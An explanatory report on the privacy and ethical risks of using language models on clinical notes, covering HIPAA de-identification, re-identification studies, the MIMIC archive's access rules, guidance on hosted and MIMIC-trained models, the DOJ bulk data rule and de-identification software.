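# Privacy and Ethical Risks of Applying Language Models to Clinical Notes

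## Clinical notes, language models and the rules on patient data

A clinical note is any free-text entry that a clinician writes in a patient's record, such as a progress note, a nursing note, a letter to another doctor, or the discharge summary at the end of a hospital stay. For a long time, few people outside the treating team read these notes, because free text is slow to search and hard to tabulate. Language models are programs that learn the patterns of written language from a very large body of text and can then analyse or produce text. Hospitals, companies and researchers now use them to summarise, code and search notes, and also train new models on the notes. Patients shared much of this information with their doctors in confidence, so these uses raise questions about who sees the text, whether anyone can identify the patient, and whether the patient would have agreed.

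### What a note contains

Most of the data that hospitals share for research is coded. Staff enter diagnoses, drugs and tests in fixed fields, using standard lists. A discharge summary is prose, and it sets out why the patient came, what the staff did and what should follow. Its Brief Hospital Course section narrates the stay. Here is an invented one, about a patient who does not exist:

> Discharge summary. Ruth Calloway, born 14 March 1973, record no. 4471902. Admitted 3 February 2026, discharged 9 February 2026. Brief Hospital Course: 52-year-old woman, drives a school bus for the Alder Falls district. Daughter Megan brought her in after three days of belly pain and a night of confusion. Sodium 118, one seizure in the ED. Urine porphobilinogen very high: acute intermittent porphyria, first attack. Four days of IV hemin, good recovery. Says she has two glasses of wine a week; I suspect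 much more since she left her husband. One new partner, HIV and syphilis tests negative. Sleeping in her sister's basement, does not want her husband to know where. Worried about her job. Plan: no alcohol. No driving until neurology review on 2 March. Genetic testing for Megan (555-0142).

Alcohol can trigger attacks of acute intermittent porphyria, a rare inherited disorder that affects the nerves, so the doctor had a medical reason to write down the suspicion about the wine. A coded record of the same stay would include Ruth's age and sex, the dates, the bill, and codes for porphyria, low sodium and a seizure. It would leave out the separation, the basement, the new partner and the doctor's doubts about her honesty.

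Researchers want clinical notes because some information in mental health, pathology and imaging exists only as prose, and because billing codes can be a poor guide to what was wrong with the patient (Ford, Pillinger and colleagues, 2025, *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text*). Ford and colleagues argue that if researchers may use only codes, the specialties that rely on prose will fall behind in evidence and their patients will lose out.

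### What language models do with notes

The most obvious use of language models is summarising notes. Ruth's six days in hospital might produce dozens of entries, and a model can draft the Brief Hospital Course from them. Models also assign billing codes and extract facts from notes into a table, for example to list every patient whose notes mention unstable housing. Some predict events, such as which patients will be back in hospital within a month.

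Training a model on clinical notes raises different privacy risks from giving notes to a finished model. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it predicts the training text well. The notes leave a trace in those numbers, and anyone who later gets the model gets the trace too. A finished model's parameters stay fixed when it summarizes a note, so privacy depends on where the computer is and who keeps a copy. The two cases can overlap, since a company that stores its customers' inputs may train on them later.

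Ford and colleagues ask whether developing a tool and running it should have different rules. Development usually requires people to read a sample of notes, because annotators have to mark the relevant words, whereas a validated tool can run over millions of notes with few human readers. Their comparison is based on how many people see the text, though, so it doesn't account for the added risk from a model that can reproduce its training notes.

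### Four ways to wrong a patient

Suppose Ruth's hospital removes her name from the note and shares it with researchers, and one of them works out that the bus driver with porphyria is Ruth. This is re-identification. Ford and colleagues distinguish it from spotting a name that the software missed, since a stray "Megan" seldom identifies anyone on its own. They describe three ways re-identification can happen: through missed identifiers, through unusual details or sequences of events, and through cracking the code that replaced the patient's number. Their examples of unusual details include living on the 14th floor of a council block with a broken lift.

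A trained model can also reproduce text or facts from its training data, which researchers call memorisation. If someone types in the little they know about Ruth, the model can fill in the rest from her note. A hospital may therefore keep every note secure and still disclose the contents by releasing the model.

Notes can reach someone who should not have them with the names still included, so that person doesn't have to deduce who the patients are. For example, an employee might paste Ruth's summary into a public chatbot, or a thief might break into a contractor's servers.

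Another risk is that a patient's notes are used in ways she never agreed to, even if nobody learns who she is. Ruth told a doctor about her marriage to get treated, but her note, even thoroughly anonymized, may help a company build a product she would have refused to support. In many studies, researchers use records without asking each patient, because an ethics board can allow this by granting a waiver of consent. People disagree about how serious this is. In Stanford HAI's *De-Identifying Medical Patient Data Doesn't Protect Our Privacy* (2021), the medical informatics professor Nigam Shah argues that whoever benefits from other patients' data has a duty to share their own. The same article describes a multibillion-dollar trade in de-identified records, which drug companies might use to find the doctors most likely to prescribe a product. Shah's argument supports research for the common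 good much better than it supports that trade.

A remedy for one of these wrongs may do nothing for another. Removing Ruth's name from her notes does not mean she agreed to their use, and the notes could still be stolen even if she signed a consent form.

### What American law requires

The Privacy Rule under HIPAA, the 1996 US health privacy law, binds healthcare providers, insurers, the clearinghouses that process their transactions, and their contractors. It covers protected health information (PHI), which is health information they hold that someone could tie to a person. The rule does not cover de-identified information. *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information*, from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), explains the two ways to de-identify PHI.

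Under Safe Harbor, the holder removes 18 kinds of identifier:

- names;
- places smaller than a state, except the first three digits of a ZIP code (the American postcode) where that area has more than 20,000 people;
- every part of a date except the year, and any age over 89;
- telephone numbers, fax numbers and email addresses;
- Social Security, medical record, health plan, account and licence numbers;
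- vehicle and device identifiers, web addresses and IP addresses;
- biometric identifiers such as voice prints, and full-face photographs;
- any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code.

The list applies to relatives, employers and household members as well as to the patient. The holder must also have no "actual knowledge" that the remaining information could identify someone.

Ruth's note contains ten such items: her name, her birth date, her record number, three other dates, the town, her daughter's name twice and a telephone number. Without them, the note still describes a 52-year-old school bus driver who left her husband, sleeps in her sister's basement and had a first attack of porphyria in 2026. The hospital is probably allowed to release what remains, though the case is not clear-cut. HHS says that "former president of the State University" would have to be removed,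 and it treats a rare birth reported in the press as identifying. But it defines actual knowledge as clear and direct knowledge, and it does not expect hospitals to presume that recipients have the skills of re-identification researchers.

Safe Harbor fits clinical notes badly because of assumptions HHS made when writing it. When commenters complained that identifiers might be buried in long text fields, HHS replied in the Federal Register (2000), the US government's official journal, that such fields had "little or no value in a de-identified information set" and that data holders would remove them anyway. HHS took the 20,000-person threshold from Census Bureau studies of how many people are unique in an area. In those studies, enlarging the area beyond about 20,000 people did little more to reduce the share of unique people if the data had six demographic variables. That point rose to 50,000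 people with ten variables and 80,000 with fifteen. HHS chose the lowest figure because it expected few variables to survive de-identification, but Ruth's note has more than six.

Under the alternative, Expert Determination, a person with suitable statistical knowledge certifies and documents that the risk of an anticipated recipient identifying anyone is "very small". HHS sets no numerical threshold for "very small" and doesn't require the expert to hold a particular degree. Some experts put an expiry date on their certificates because the outside information available to someone trying to identify patients keeps growing.

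HHS acknowledges that the risk of re-identification under either de-identification method is "not zero". The holder may still give away or sell the data without a data use agreement. A Boston hospital uses this kind of contract to share its MIMIC archive of notes with researchers. HHS also said in 2000 that it had no authority over outsiders who re-identify people.

### The governor's hospital record

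One demonstration shaped much of Safe Harbor. In 1997 Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student at MIT, learned that Massachusetts was releasing hospital data on state employees without names but with birth date, sex and five-digit ZIP code. *Only You, Your Doctor, and Many Others May Know* describes the calculation that made her suspicious. Multiplying 365 birthdays by two sexes and about 78 years of life gives 56,940 combinations, but an average ZIP code has only about 25,000 residents, so most people should have a combination that no one else in their ZIP code shares. For $20 she bought the voter list for Cambridge, where the governor, William Weld, lived. None of the other 54,805 voters on the list shared his combination, and only one hospital record matched it, so she could identify that record as his.

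A quasi-identifier is a detail, such as a birth date or ZIP code, that doesn't identify anyone alone but can do so in combination with others. A linkage attack matches such details against a source that includes names. Sweeney (2000), in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, estimated from the 1990 census that birth date, sex and ZIP code were enough to uniquely identify 87 per cent of Americans. Golle, in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, put the figure at 63 per cent using the 2000 census. By either estimate, a table that includes all three details puts many of the people in it at risk of re-identification.

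Industry commenters wanted ZIP codes and birth dates left off the Safe Harbor list. HHS refused, writing in the Federal Register (2000) that it remained "convinced by the evidence found in the MIT study", meaning Sweeney's. As a concession, it allowed the year of birth and the three-digit ZIP code.

The epidemiologist Daniel Barth-Jones thinks people have drawn too much from the story. Barth-Jones (2012), in *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information*, notes that the voter list covered only about 55 per cent of Cambridge's residents, so an unlisted man could have shared Weld's birthday and ZIP code. With 174 men of Weld's age in that ZIP code, the chance that none of the others shared his birthday is (364/365)^173, or about 62 per cent. This understates the chance that Sweeney's match was correct, because the voter list had already ruled out the registered men.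 If 35 per cent of the men were unregistered, the rate Barth-Jones gives for Cambridge adults, only about 61 remain possible matches and the chance of a correct match rises to about 85 per cent.

Barth-Jones's stronger point is that Weld's case was untypical. Weld had collapsed on a public stage, and newspapers had reported the hospital, the tests and the diagnosis, so anyone who followed the news could find his record without a voter list. Barth-Jones is right about the risk from strangers, but Ruth's husband, employer and neighbours all know things about her that are in the note, and they might recognise her from it.

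Safe Harbor blocks the original attack. Barth-Jones calculates that under today's rules Weld would be one of about 7,300 men of the same age in the same three-digit area. He also cites a government test in which a team with commercial data correctly matched only two of about 15,000 Safe Harbor records. Sweeney objects that such tests repeat her 1997 method and ignore others. She later matched newspaper reports of accidents and assaults to hospital records sold by Washington State, and identified the patient's record for 35 of 81 reports. Those records had more detail than Safe Harbor allows, but in *Risks to Patient Privacy*, Yoo, Thaler and colleagues repeated the exercise on data reduced to the Safe Harbor standard and still matched 3.2 per cent of the names in Maine and 10.6 per cent in Vermont. These studies all used coded data. In *Paradox of De-identification*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues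 (2026) argue that notes pose a greater risk, because the diagnoses and hobbies that Safe Harbor leaves in place are themselves clues to identity. They tested this claim on notes from the NYU Langone hospital in New York.

### Pseudonymised and anonymous data in Europe and Britain

European and British law has no equivalent of Safe Harbor's list of 18 identifiers. Data is anonymous, and outside data protection law, only if nobody could identify the person by any means reasonably likely to be used. Pseudonymised data, which someone could link back to a person using extra information such as a key matching code numbers to names, generally remains personal data with the law's full protection. Ford and colleagues treat de-identified notes as pseudonymised because they still contain dated sequences of events that may be unique to one patient. A note that an American hospital could sell freely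 after Safe Harbor de-identification may therefore still be personal data in the EU or UK.

Whether coded notes are personal data can also depend on who holds them. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) concerned pseudonymised data that an EU agency had passed to a third party after a bank failed. According to Inside Privacy's *EU Court of Justice Clarifies the Concept of Personal Data*, the court held that the status of such data depends on the circumstances, including whether the recipient can reasonably identify the people in it. Ruth's hospital would still hold personal data because it has the key, but a university that received the coded notes and could not reasonably identify her might not. The ICO, Britain's data regulator, applies a similar test in *About this guidance* (2025), which requires the risk of identification to be "sufficiently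 remote".

### Recall and AUROC

Research on these risks often uses two scores. One is recall, the share of true identifiers that a de-identification tool finds. If a tool catches nine of the ten in Ruth's note, its recall is 0.9, and the tenth stays in the text. Recall weights every miss equally, although leaving in "2 March" matters far less than leaving in "Ruth Calloway". It also depends on what the testers counted as an identifier, so a tool that finds all ten scores 1.0 even if the note still describes a bus driver with porphyria, which could be enough to identify the patient.

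AUROC measures how well a method separates two groups, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. For example, an attacker might have a test that scores how likely it is that a model was trained on a given patient's notes. If two patients in the training data score 0.9 and 0.4, and two outside it score 0.6 and 0.2, there are four ways to pair a patient from each group. The patient from the training data scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Because this is an average over all pairs, it can hide a few patients about whom the attacker is nearly certain.

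### What exposure can cost

The harm to Ruth depends on who finds out. Her employer would learn that a woman who drives children has had a seizure and may drink heavily. Her husband would learn where she sleeps, which could put her in danger. Neighbours might judge her for having had an HIV test, even though it was negative. The note would also reveal a possible genetic disorder in her daughter, who was not the patient. Other notes could lead to prosecution, for instance if they mention illegal drugs or an abortion in a state that bans it.

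There is little proof that re-identification leads to such harms. Sweeney cites a 1996 survey in which a third of 84 large American companies said they used employees' medical records in hiring, firing or promotion, though she does not vouch for the answers. She found no reported privacy violation from any state hospital database, and Barth-Jones says verified re-identifications are known to have harmed very few people, if any. Sweeney's explanation for the lack of reports is that most patients do not know these databases exist and could not trace a lost job or a refused loan back to one. If she is right, the lack of complaints is weak evidence that the databases are safe.

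Patients who fear exposure may also tell their doctors less. Jiang and colleagues stress that good care depends on patients being honest, and Stanford HAI's article describes honest communication as one of the oldest reasons for medical secrecy. Ruth admitted to drinking two glasses of wine a week, but she might have admitted to none if she had expected her notes to be shared. Her doctor would then have had less reason to warn her about what could cause the next attack.

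## MIMIC: how one hospital's notes are shared with researchers

The Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care, or MIMIC, is an archive of de-identified records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a teaching hospital in Boston. MIT's Laboratory for Computational Physiology builds it and releases it through PhysioNet, a website for sharing medical research data. MIMIC is free, but researchers must take a course, get approval and sign a data use agreement before downloading it.

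The Boston group was sharing data long before MIMIC. According to Merchant's *How a medical database developed at MIT evolved into a global standard*, researchers at MIT and Beth Israel began collecting heart recordings in 1975 and expected fewer than a dozen other groups to want them. They mailed out about 100 copies over the following decade, and the recordings became PhysioNet's first database in 1999.

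### What the archive holds

MIMIC-II covered 2001 to 2007. MIMIC-III extended the coverage to 2012 and held the records of more than 40,000 intensive care patients. The current version, MIMIC-IV, first came out in 2020. According to the MIT Laboratory for Computational Physiology's *MIMIC-IV Database Release* (2020), the main changes in MIMIC-IV included links to other sources, such as chest X-rays, and an approximate year of admission for each patient.

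*MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024) describes version 3.1, which covers 364,627 patients from 2008 to 2022. Of these, 223,452 stayed in the hospital at least once and the other 141,175 only visited the emergency department. Only about 18 per cent of the patients spent time in intensive care, although the archive is named for it. In 2022 the team withdrew the records of 15,748 patients from the public release to keep as a private test set.

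The MIMIC-IV notes are released separately from the coded tables. *MIMIC-IV-Note* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2023) contains 331,794 discharge summaries from 145,915 patients and 2,321,355 radiology reports from 237,427 patients. Researchers who want nursing notes or daily progress notes still have to use MIMIC-III. The MIMIC-IV notes came out in January 2023, eighteen months before the team added stays from 2020 to 2022 to the coded tables.

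A patient number links each note to the same person's laboratory results, prescriptions and, for some patients, X-rays. This makes the notes far more useful because researchers can compare what the doctor wrote with what the tests found. But anyone who recognised Ruth from her discharge summary would also have the rest of her record.

The hospital's ethics board approved the sharing and waived the requirement for consent, so nobody asked the patients. Johnson and colleagues cite research in which the public broadly supported sharing records, including free text, for the common good. But those studies come mostly from Britain and Ireland, and general support doesn't show whether a particular patient in Boston would have agreed.

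### Removing names and dates

The team de-identified the notes to meet Safe Harbor. It ran two programs over the text, one built from hand-written rules and the other a neural network trained to spot identifiers, and removed whatever either one flagged. This removes some harmless words, but an identifier stays in only if both programs miss it.

Three underscores replace every identifier, whatever its length or kind. Ruth's summary would open with three underscores each for her name, birth date and record number. The rest of her story would probably remain in the text.

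In an earlier test, the method found 99.9 per cent of the identifiers in radiology reports. That is very good, but if each of the archive's 2.3 million reports had contained just one identifier, about 2,300 would remain in the text. Radiology reports also tend to follow a template, whereas a discharge summary is a long narrative in which a daughter's name can appear anywhere, so the figure may not apply to summaries. Johnson and colleagues report that a manual review of the summaries found no identifiers, but they don't say how many the reviewers read.

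Researchers need dates in the coded tables to work out, for example, how long after a drug a patient's blood pressure fell. The team therefore shifted all of each patient's dates by the same random number of days, into the years 2100 to 2200. Ruth's stay from 3 to 9 February 2026 might become 11 to 17 August 2137, which is still six days. Another patient with a stay in August 2137 would have had a different shift, so the two may have been in the hospital in different years.

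This blocks a search by admission date, which would have found Governor Weld. Someone who knew the date from a newspaper could narrow a search of MIMIC only to a three-year band, such as 2017 to 2019, which is less precise than the exact year that Safe Harbor allows. The team also put everyone over 89 into a single age group and removed the record of any death more than a year after the patient's last discharge.

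But the time between events stays the same. Someone who knew that a friend had gone into the hospital twice, 37 days apart, could look for that gap. They would also know which hospital the records came from, because PhysioNet names it.

### Getting access

Under HIPAA, the hospital could post all this data on an open website, since data de-identified under Safe Harbor can be shared without a contract. The MIMIC team restricted access anyway because the records still contain detailed information about patients' care.

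An applicant first takes an online course in research on human subjects and sends PhysioNet the completion report. PhysioNet's staff then check who the applicant is, a step called credentialing. MIT tells students and postdoctoral researchers to name their supervisor as a reference. Anyone not listed in their organisation's directory must also name a supervisor or colleague, and nobody may name themselves. Approval can take several business days, and in June 2026 PhysioNet warned of "significant delays" after staffing changes. Once approved, the researcher signs the agreement for each dataset, then uses the data through a cloud service, which MIT recommends, or downloads a copy.

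Credentialing establishes that a real person with some professional standing wants the data. PhysioNet doesn't inspect that person's computer, and it can't see what happens to the files after a download. A secure data environment, such as those in the British health service, keeps the records on a system where the custodian can watch their use. PhysioNet has been making downloads easier. Its *2026 News* (2026) lists the November release of a tool that lets a signed-in user download a whole dataset with one typed command.

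### The ten clauses

By signing PhysioNet's agreement, a researcher makes these promises:

1. not to try to identify any person or institution in the data;
2. to take reasonable care not to disclose anyone's identity in a publication or other communication;
3. not to share access to the data with anyone else;
4. to take reasonable care to keep the data physically and electronically secure;
5. to report promptly, by email, any information that might allow identification, and where it is;
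6. to use the data only for lawful scientific research;
7. to have completed the training, and to send proof of it;
8. to state the general purpose of the work when applying;
9. to publish the code behind any results that they release openly;
10. to keep these obligations even after either side ends the agreement.

Each researcher must sign these promises individually, and one person's signature doesn't allow them to share the files, even with someone in the same office. The fifth clause also makes every user a check on the de-identification software, which matters when two programs have to cover millions of notes. The clause may also help when a user recognizes a patient by accident. A nurse who once treated Ruth and later takes up research might recognize her from the summary. That wouldn't break the first promise, because the nurse wasn't trying to identify anyone, but the nurse should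 report the passage.

The ninth clause is meant to let others check the research. It may also help privacy a little, since published code can show that a researcher sent the notes to an outside company.

The agreement contains no fine, no right for PhysioNet to audit anyone and no date by which a user must delete the files.

### Sending notes to hosted models

The promise not to share access with anyone else was easy to follow when the concern was sharing with colleagues, but hosted language models make it harder. These models run on their provider's computers, and people reach them through a website or an API, which lets one program send requests to another. A researcher who asks such a model to summarise a discharge summary sends the summary to the provider, which may then keep a copy, let its staff read it while checking for misuse, or train a later model on it.

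PhysioNet first dealt with this in *Responsible use of MIMIC data with online services like GPT* (2023), dated 18 April, five months after the launch of ChatGPT. It said that the agreement prohibited sending the data through the APIs of companies like OpenAI, or using it in ChatGPT. It suggested using Amazon's Bedrock instead, or Microsoft's Azure, which offers OpenAI's models, if the researcher opted out of human review. PhysioNet supplied the reasons to give on Microsoft's opt-out form, including that the researcher had no right to let Microsoft process the data for abuse detection. The list now also includes Google's Gemini, which PhysioNet must have added later, because Google had not yet introduced that name in April 2023. PhysioNet's justification for listing Anthropic's Claude is that the company doesn't train on users' inputs by default and doesn't routinely have people review them.

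The 2023 advice therefore relied on each company's policies as they stood when PhysioNet checked them. In September 2025, PhysioNet's *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025) stopped recommending named services and made researchers responsible for checking the services they use. PhysioNet now "strongly" recommends a local model, which runs on machines the researcher controls, so the notes aren't sent to anyone else. Researchers who use a cloud service or an API instead must make sure that it retains no data, and PhysioNet advises them to confirm that the service doesn't train on the data or let people review it. If they can't verify this, they should not use the service.

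PhysioNet also warned that a promise of "zero data retention" may not be enough, because a service can still log or cache what it processes. It said companies may change their policies without notice, and that it could not verify any company's practices itself.

Both statements say that the agreement prohibits sending the data through APIs, but then explain how to send it through some of them. The most sensible reading is that using a company that doesn't keep, read or learn from the notes is more like renting a computer than sharing the notes with another person. That distinction is reasonable, but it depends on what the company does with the notes, which neither PhysioNet nor the researcher can see.

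All this poses limited danger to MIMIC patients because their names have already been removed from the notes, unlike the names in a summary that a doctor pastes into a public chatbot straight from the record.

### The Justice Department's rule

A federal rule now also limits who can have data like MIMIC. In February 2024 President Biden signed an executive order to keep large collections of Americans' sensitive data away from certain foreign governments. The Justice Department implemented the order through its Data Security Program, which took effect in April 2025 and covers China (with Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. The Department of Justice's *Data Security* calls the measures "effectively export controls" and lists espionage, surveillance and the development of AI among the uses that concern the department.

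The Department of Justice's rule, *Access To U.S. Sensitive Personal Data And Government-Related Data*, applies to health data once it involves more than 10,000 Americans within twelve months. MIMIC-IV has about 36 times that many patients. Removing names makes no difference, because the rule covers bulk data "regardless of whether the data is anonymized, pseudonymized, de-identified, or encrypted".

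Some companies and researchers who commented on the draft wanted it to cover only data that identifies people. The Department of Justice's *Preventing Access to US Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025) rejects this because the listed countries may be able to re-identify the data. It also argues that details of someone's psychology or behaviour could help an intelligence service recruit that person through blackmail. Ruth drives a school bus, but a note like hers about a naval officer's drinking and separation would be useful to such a service.

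HHS does not ask hospitals to plan for expert re-identifiers, whereas the Justice Department assumes the attacker is a government with skilled staff and other large datasets to match the records against. Both positions are reasonable for their purposes, and under them the same discharge summary can be safe to give away in Boston but illegal to license to a company in Beijing.

PhysioNet announced its response in July 2025 in *Access Restrictions Under DOJ Data Security Program* (2025). It now blocks certain controlled-access datasets for users who connect from the six countries, have affiliations there, or are "covered persons" under the rule. PhysioNet did not list the datasets, but MIMIC is far above the threshold. It added that the block was not a judgement on anyone's research.

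Nationality alone doesn't make someone a covered person. As CU Anschutz's *Bulk Sensitive Data Access Rule* explains, anyone physically in the United States counts as a US person whatever their citizenship, so a Chinese student in Boston can still use MIMIC unless the Attorney General has designated them a covered person. A Chinese citizen who lives in Germany isn't one either, unless they work for a covered organisation. PhysioNet's filter is cruder, since an American professor visiting Shanghai is not a covered person but would connect from a blocked address.

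It is less clear that the rule required the block. Its outright ban covers "data brokerage", which means selling data, licensing access to it or similar commercial dealings. PhysioNet charges nothing, although its users do sign a licence, and under one of the rule's own examples, unpaid sharing between co-authors is not brokerage. The University of Washington's *Exempt Data Transactions* adds that federally funded research may be exempt, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) helps pay for MIMIC. But NIH has separately barred institutions in the listed countries from its own controlled-access data, and PhysioNet cited that ban too. Healthcare Law Insights' *Department of Justice Bulk Sensitive Personal Data Transfer Rule* (2026) lists civil penalties of up to $377,700 per violation or twice the value of the deal, and up to 20 years in prison for wilful violations, which makes PhysioNet's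 cautious reading understandable.

The Justice Department's rule also excludes data that is already lawfully available through unrestricted, open-access repositories. It covers MIMIC partly because the team restricts access to the archive. If the hospital had made the archive public years ago, as HIPAA allowed, the rule would probably not apply to it.

In July 2026 the rule still named the same six countries, and PhysioNet's news up to November includes no new statement on language models and no announcement that the block has been lifted. The block doesn't affect copies that people in those countries downloaded before July 2025.

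### Models trained on MIMIC

None of the agreement's ten clauses mentions trained models, and developers have released models trained on the notes under different terms. In 2019 Emily Alsentzer and colleagues released a version of ClinicalBERT, a language model trained on about two million MIMIC-III notes. Anyone can download its weights (its parameters) without signing anything. Me-LLaMA, a family of much larger models from 2024, was trained on medical literature and MIMIC notes. Its developers put the weights on PhysioNet, so users need the same credentials and signature as for the notes.

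There is a decent case for releasing ClinicalBERT's weights openly. De-identification software had already removed names from the training notes, so the model could reveal only names the software had missed. ClinicalBERT is also poorly suited to recovering notes, because it learned to predict hidden words rather than write whole passages. And open weights help people who could never get credentials, such as a programmer at a small hospital.

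PhysioNet takes the stricter view that people should treat any model derived from MIMIC as containing sensitive information and share it only on PhysioNet under the same agreement. It published this guideline in April 2024, and the guideline is still in PhysioNet's *Latest News* (2026). A model like Me-LLaMA writes fluent prose and has far more parameters in which to store its training text. If it can reproduce a note, posting the model shares that note with people who never signed the agreement. Nobody can withdraw weights once strangers have copied them, so an extraction method invented in 2030 could still be used on a model from 2024.

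The Justice Department's rule gives a similar example. A company trains a chatbot on bulk health data, which the chatbot can reproduce when prompted, and knowingly sells subscriptions worldwide, including to its parent in a listed country. The department treats this as giving access to the data itself. Because the example involves paid subscriptions, it doesn't settle how the rule applies when a university posts model weights for free.

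The main question is therefore how much of its training data a model can recite, and researchers have begun to measure this on models trained on MIMIC and on other patient records. For large models that generate text, PhysioNet's guideline seems right until developers can show that their models reveal little of that data. The drawback is that the agreement allows only scientific research, so on a plain reading a hospital could not use a model released under it to draft summaries for its own patients. CogStack, a British project that builds tools for searching health records, has tried a middle course with a public demonstration of Foresight, a MIMIC-trained model that forecasts a patient's future diagnoses. Visitors can use the model without getting a copy of its weights, and whoever runs the demonstration can take it down.

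### Use and enforcement

MIMIC has clear benefits for research. More than 5,600 publications cite MIMIC-IV alone. Around 2009, Tom Pollard was a doctoral student in London, studying critically ill patients in a hospital system that had plenty of data but little of it in a form fit for research. Pollard found MIMIC online, based much of the dissertation on it and now helps run PhysioNet. Ziad Obermeyer, a health researcher at Berkeley, argues in Merchant's article that when data is slow and expensive to get, researchers first give up the risky ideas that might have mattered most.

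Evidence of harm is harder to find. PhysioNet's news from April 2024 to November 2026 includes no reports of a breach, an unauthorised copy or an injured patient. This is mildly reassuring, but PhysioNet would usually learn of a violation only if the violator published it or somebody else reported it. Patients are unlikely to complain, since nobody told them they were in the archive. If PhysioNet caught someone, it could end their access and refuse them in future, but it couldn't retrieve the files. HHS has no authority over outsiders, so the protection depends mostly on researchers keeping to the agreement they signed.

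Deliberate snooping is probably rare, because researchers would risk their careers and have little reason to look for a stranger in a Boston hospital's records. Carelessness is more likely, such as pasting a note into the wrong chatbot or uploading a file of examples along with the code that clause nine requires. PhysioNet has twice had to answer questions about online services, which suggests that many users were unsure what they had promised. For most patients, such a mistake would expose a few paragraphs about an unnamed person with pneumonia. It would be worse for someone like Ruth, because the people who could recognise her have not signed the agreement.

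MIT Jameel Clinic's *PhysioNet at 25* reports that the PhysioNet team expects to need stronger oversight and may have to give up some openness to protect privacy.

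## The 2014 i2b2 corpus and the software that removes identifiers

The MIMIC team used software to remove names because people are slow at it and miss identifiers. In one test, 14 clinicians searched about 130 notes for identifiers, and the share each found ranged from 63% to 94%. *De-identification of Patient Notes with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Dernoncourt, Lee et al., 2016) cites this test and estimates that having two people read every MIMIC note, 100 million words in all, would cost at least $500,000.

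To write or test de-identification software, developers need notes with every identifier already marked. Hospitals can't share such notes freely because the marks show where the patients' names are. The 2014 i2b2/UTHealth corpus avoids this problem by replacing the identifiers in real notes with invented ones, and most studies of de-identification tools report scores on it or on related corpora.

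### Real notes with invented names

According to Harvard Medical School, the i2b2 centre (Informatics for Integrating Biology and the Bedside) operated from 2004 to 2014 at Partners HealthCare, a Boston hospital group, and shared notes from the group's research registry. The school now maintains the corpora under the name n2c2. According to n2c2's *Data Sets*, the 2014 corpus contains 1,304 records describing 296 Partners patients, chosen to help researchers study how heart disease develops in people with diabetes. People sometimes mistake it for MIMIC data, probably because a 2018 n2c2 corpus includes 505 discharge summaries from MIMIC-III.

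The annotators went well beyond Safe Harbor, marking names, occupations, locations, ages, dates, contact details and ID numbers. In Ruth's note they would have marked the ten items that Safe Harbor removes, plus her age and her job as a school bus driver. Across the corpus they marked 28,867 identifiers, about 22 per record. The organisers then replaced each one with a realistic substitute, or surrogate, of the same type. Ruth Calloway might become Elaine Porter, and all her dates would move by the same amount, as in MIMIC.

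Ten teams submitted 22 systems to the 2014 competition, and later developers have used the corpus to train and compare tools. New users may struggle to get access. n2c2 describes the data as free to approved users who sign an agreement, but Burkin (2026), in *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors*, reports that it was closed to new registration. n2c2 will not release a 2016 set of 1,000 psychiatric intake notes because of limits set by an ethics board. *An Extensible Evaluation Framework Applied to Clinical Text Deidentification Natural Language Processing* instead reports that those notes were public until privacy concerns led to their withdrawal.

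### Rules and dictionaries

The oldest tools, such as PhysioNet's deid program from 2008, use hand-written patterns and word lists. A pattern for three digits, a hyphen and four digits would find the telephone number in Ruth's note, and other patterns would find the dates and the record number. Lists of common names would catch Ruth, Megan and probably Calloway.

The town's name is harder to remove correctly because alder is a tree and "falls" is a common word in hospital notes. A program that always removed "falls" would damage many records. Dernoncourt and colleagues give the example of "Mr. Parkinson", whose name must be removed without also removing "Parkinson's disease".

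Philter, a tool from the University of California, San Francisco, uses patterns and dictionaries to remove identifiers. Burkin ran it on 1,307 nursing notes from Beth Israel Deaconess, and it found 91 per cent of the identifiers. But its precision, the share of removed items that were identifiers, was only 7 per cent, and it deleted nearly 8 per cent of the harmless text. On the same notes, deid found 97 per cent of the identifiers with a precision of 73 per cent. However, deid's developers built it on those notes, so its result is close to a best case.

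Rule-based programs need no training examples, and a hospital can see why one removed a word. Staff can also add local lists. In Burkin's test, deid's list of hospital names raised recall by 11 points. But someone has to write and maintain the lists for each hospital, and a misspelt name may match none of them.

### Neural taggers

A neural tagger learns from marked notes to give every word a label, such as patient name, date or nothing. Dernoncourt and colleagues built the first one for clinical notes, using recurrent networks, which process a text word by word and keep a summary of the earlier words.

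Their system first turns each word into a list of numbers, partly from its spelling, so that an unfamiliar surname can still resemble other surnames. One network then processes the note forwards and another processes it backwards, and together they estimate the probability of each label for each word. Some labels tend to follow others, as a ZIP code follows a state, so the system then picks the most likely sequence of labels. In Ruth's note, the words "school bus for the" before Alder Falls and "district" after it would suggest that it is a place. The system found 97.4 per cent of the identifiers in its i2b2 test notes.

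BERT and its variant RoBERTa are transformers, a later design that compares all the words in a passage with one another at once. Developers first train them to predict hidden words in ordinary text, then train them further on notes with the identifiers marked. Many hospitals can run these models on their own computers, without sending the raw notes elsewhere.

The main weakness of taggers is that they may learn patterns specific to one hospital's notes. Moore, Ranisau and colleagues (2023), in *Pyclipse, a library for deidentification of free-text clinical notes*, ran six tools on six collections of notes, and every tool did worse than its developers had reported. A RoBERTa tagger trained on i2b2 found 72 per cent of the names in i2b2's own test notes but only 39 per cent in the Beth Israel nursing notes. Two dictionary tools, deid and PyDeID, each found 97 per cent of the names in the nursing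 notes. Moore and colleagues suspect that the tagger had learned to find names by their position, since most names in i2b2 are at the top of the document near the record number, while names in nursing notes can appear anywhere.

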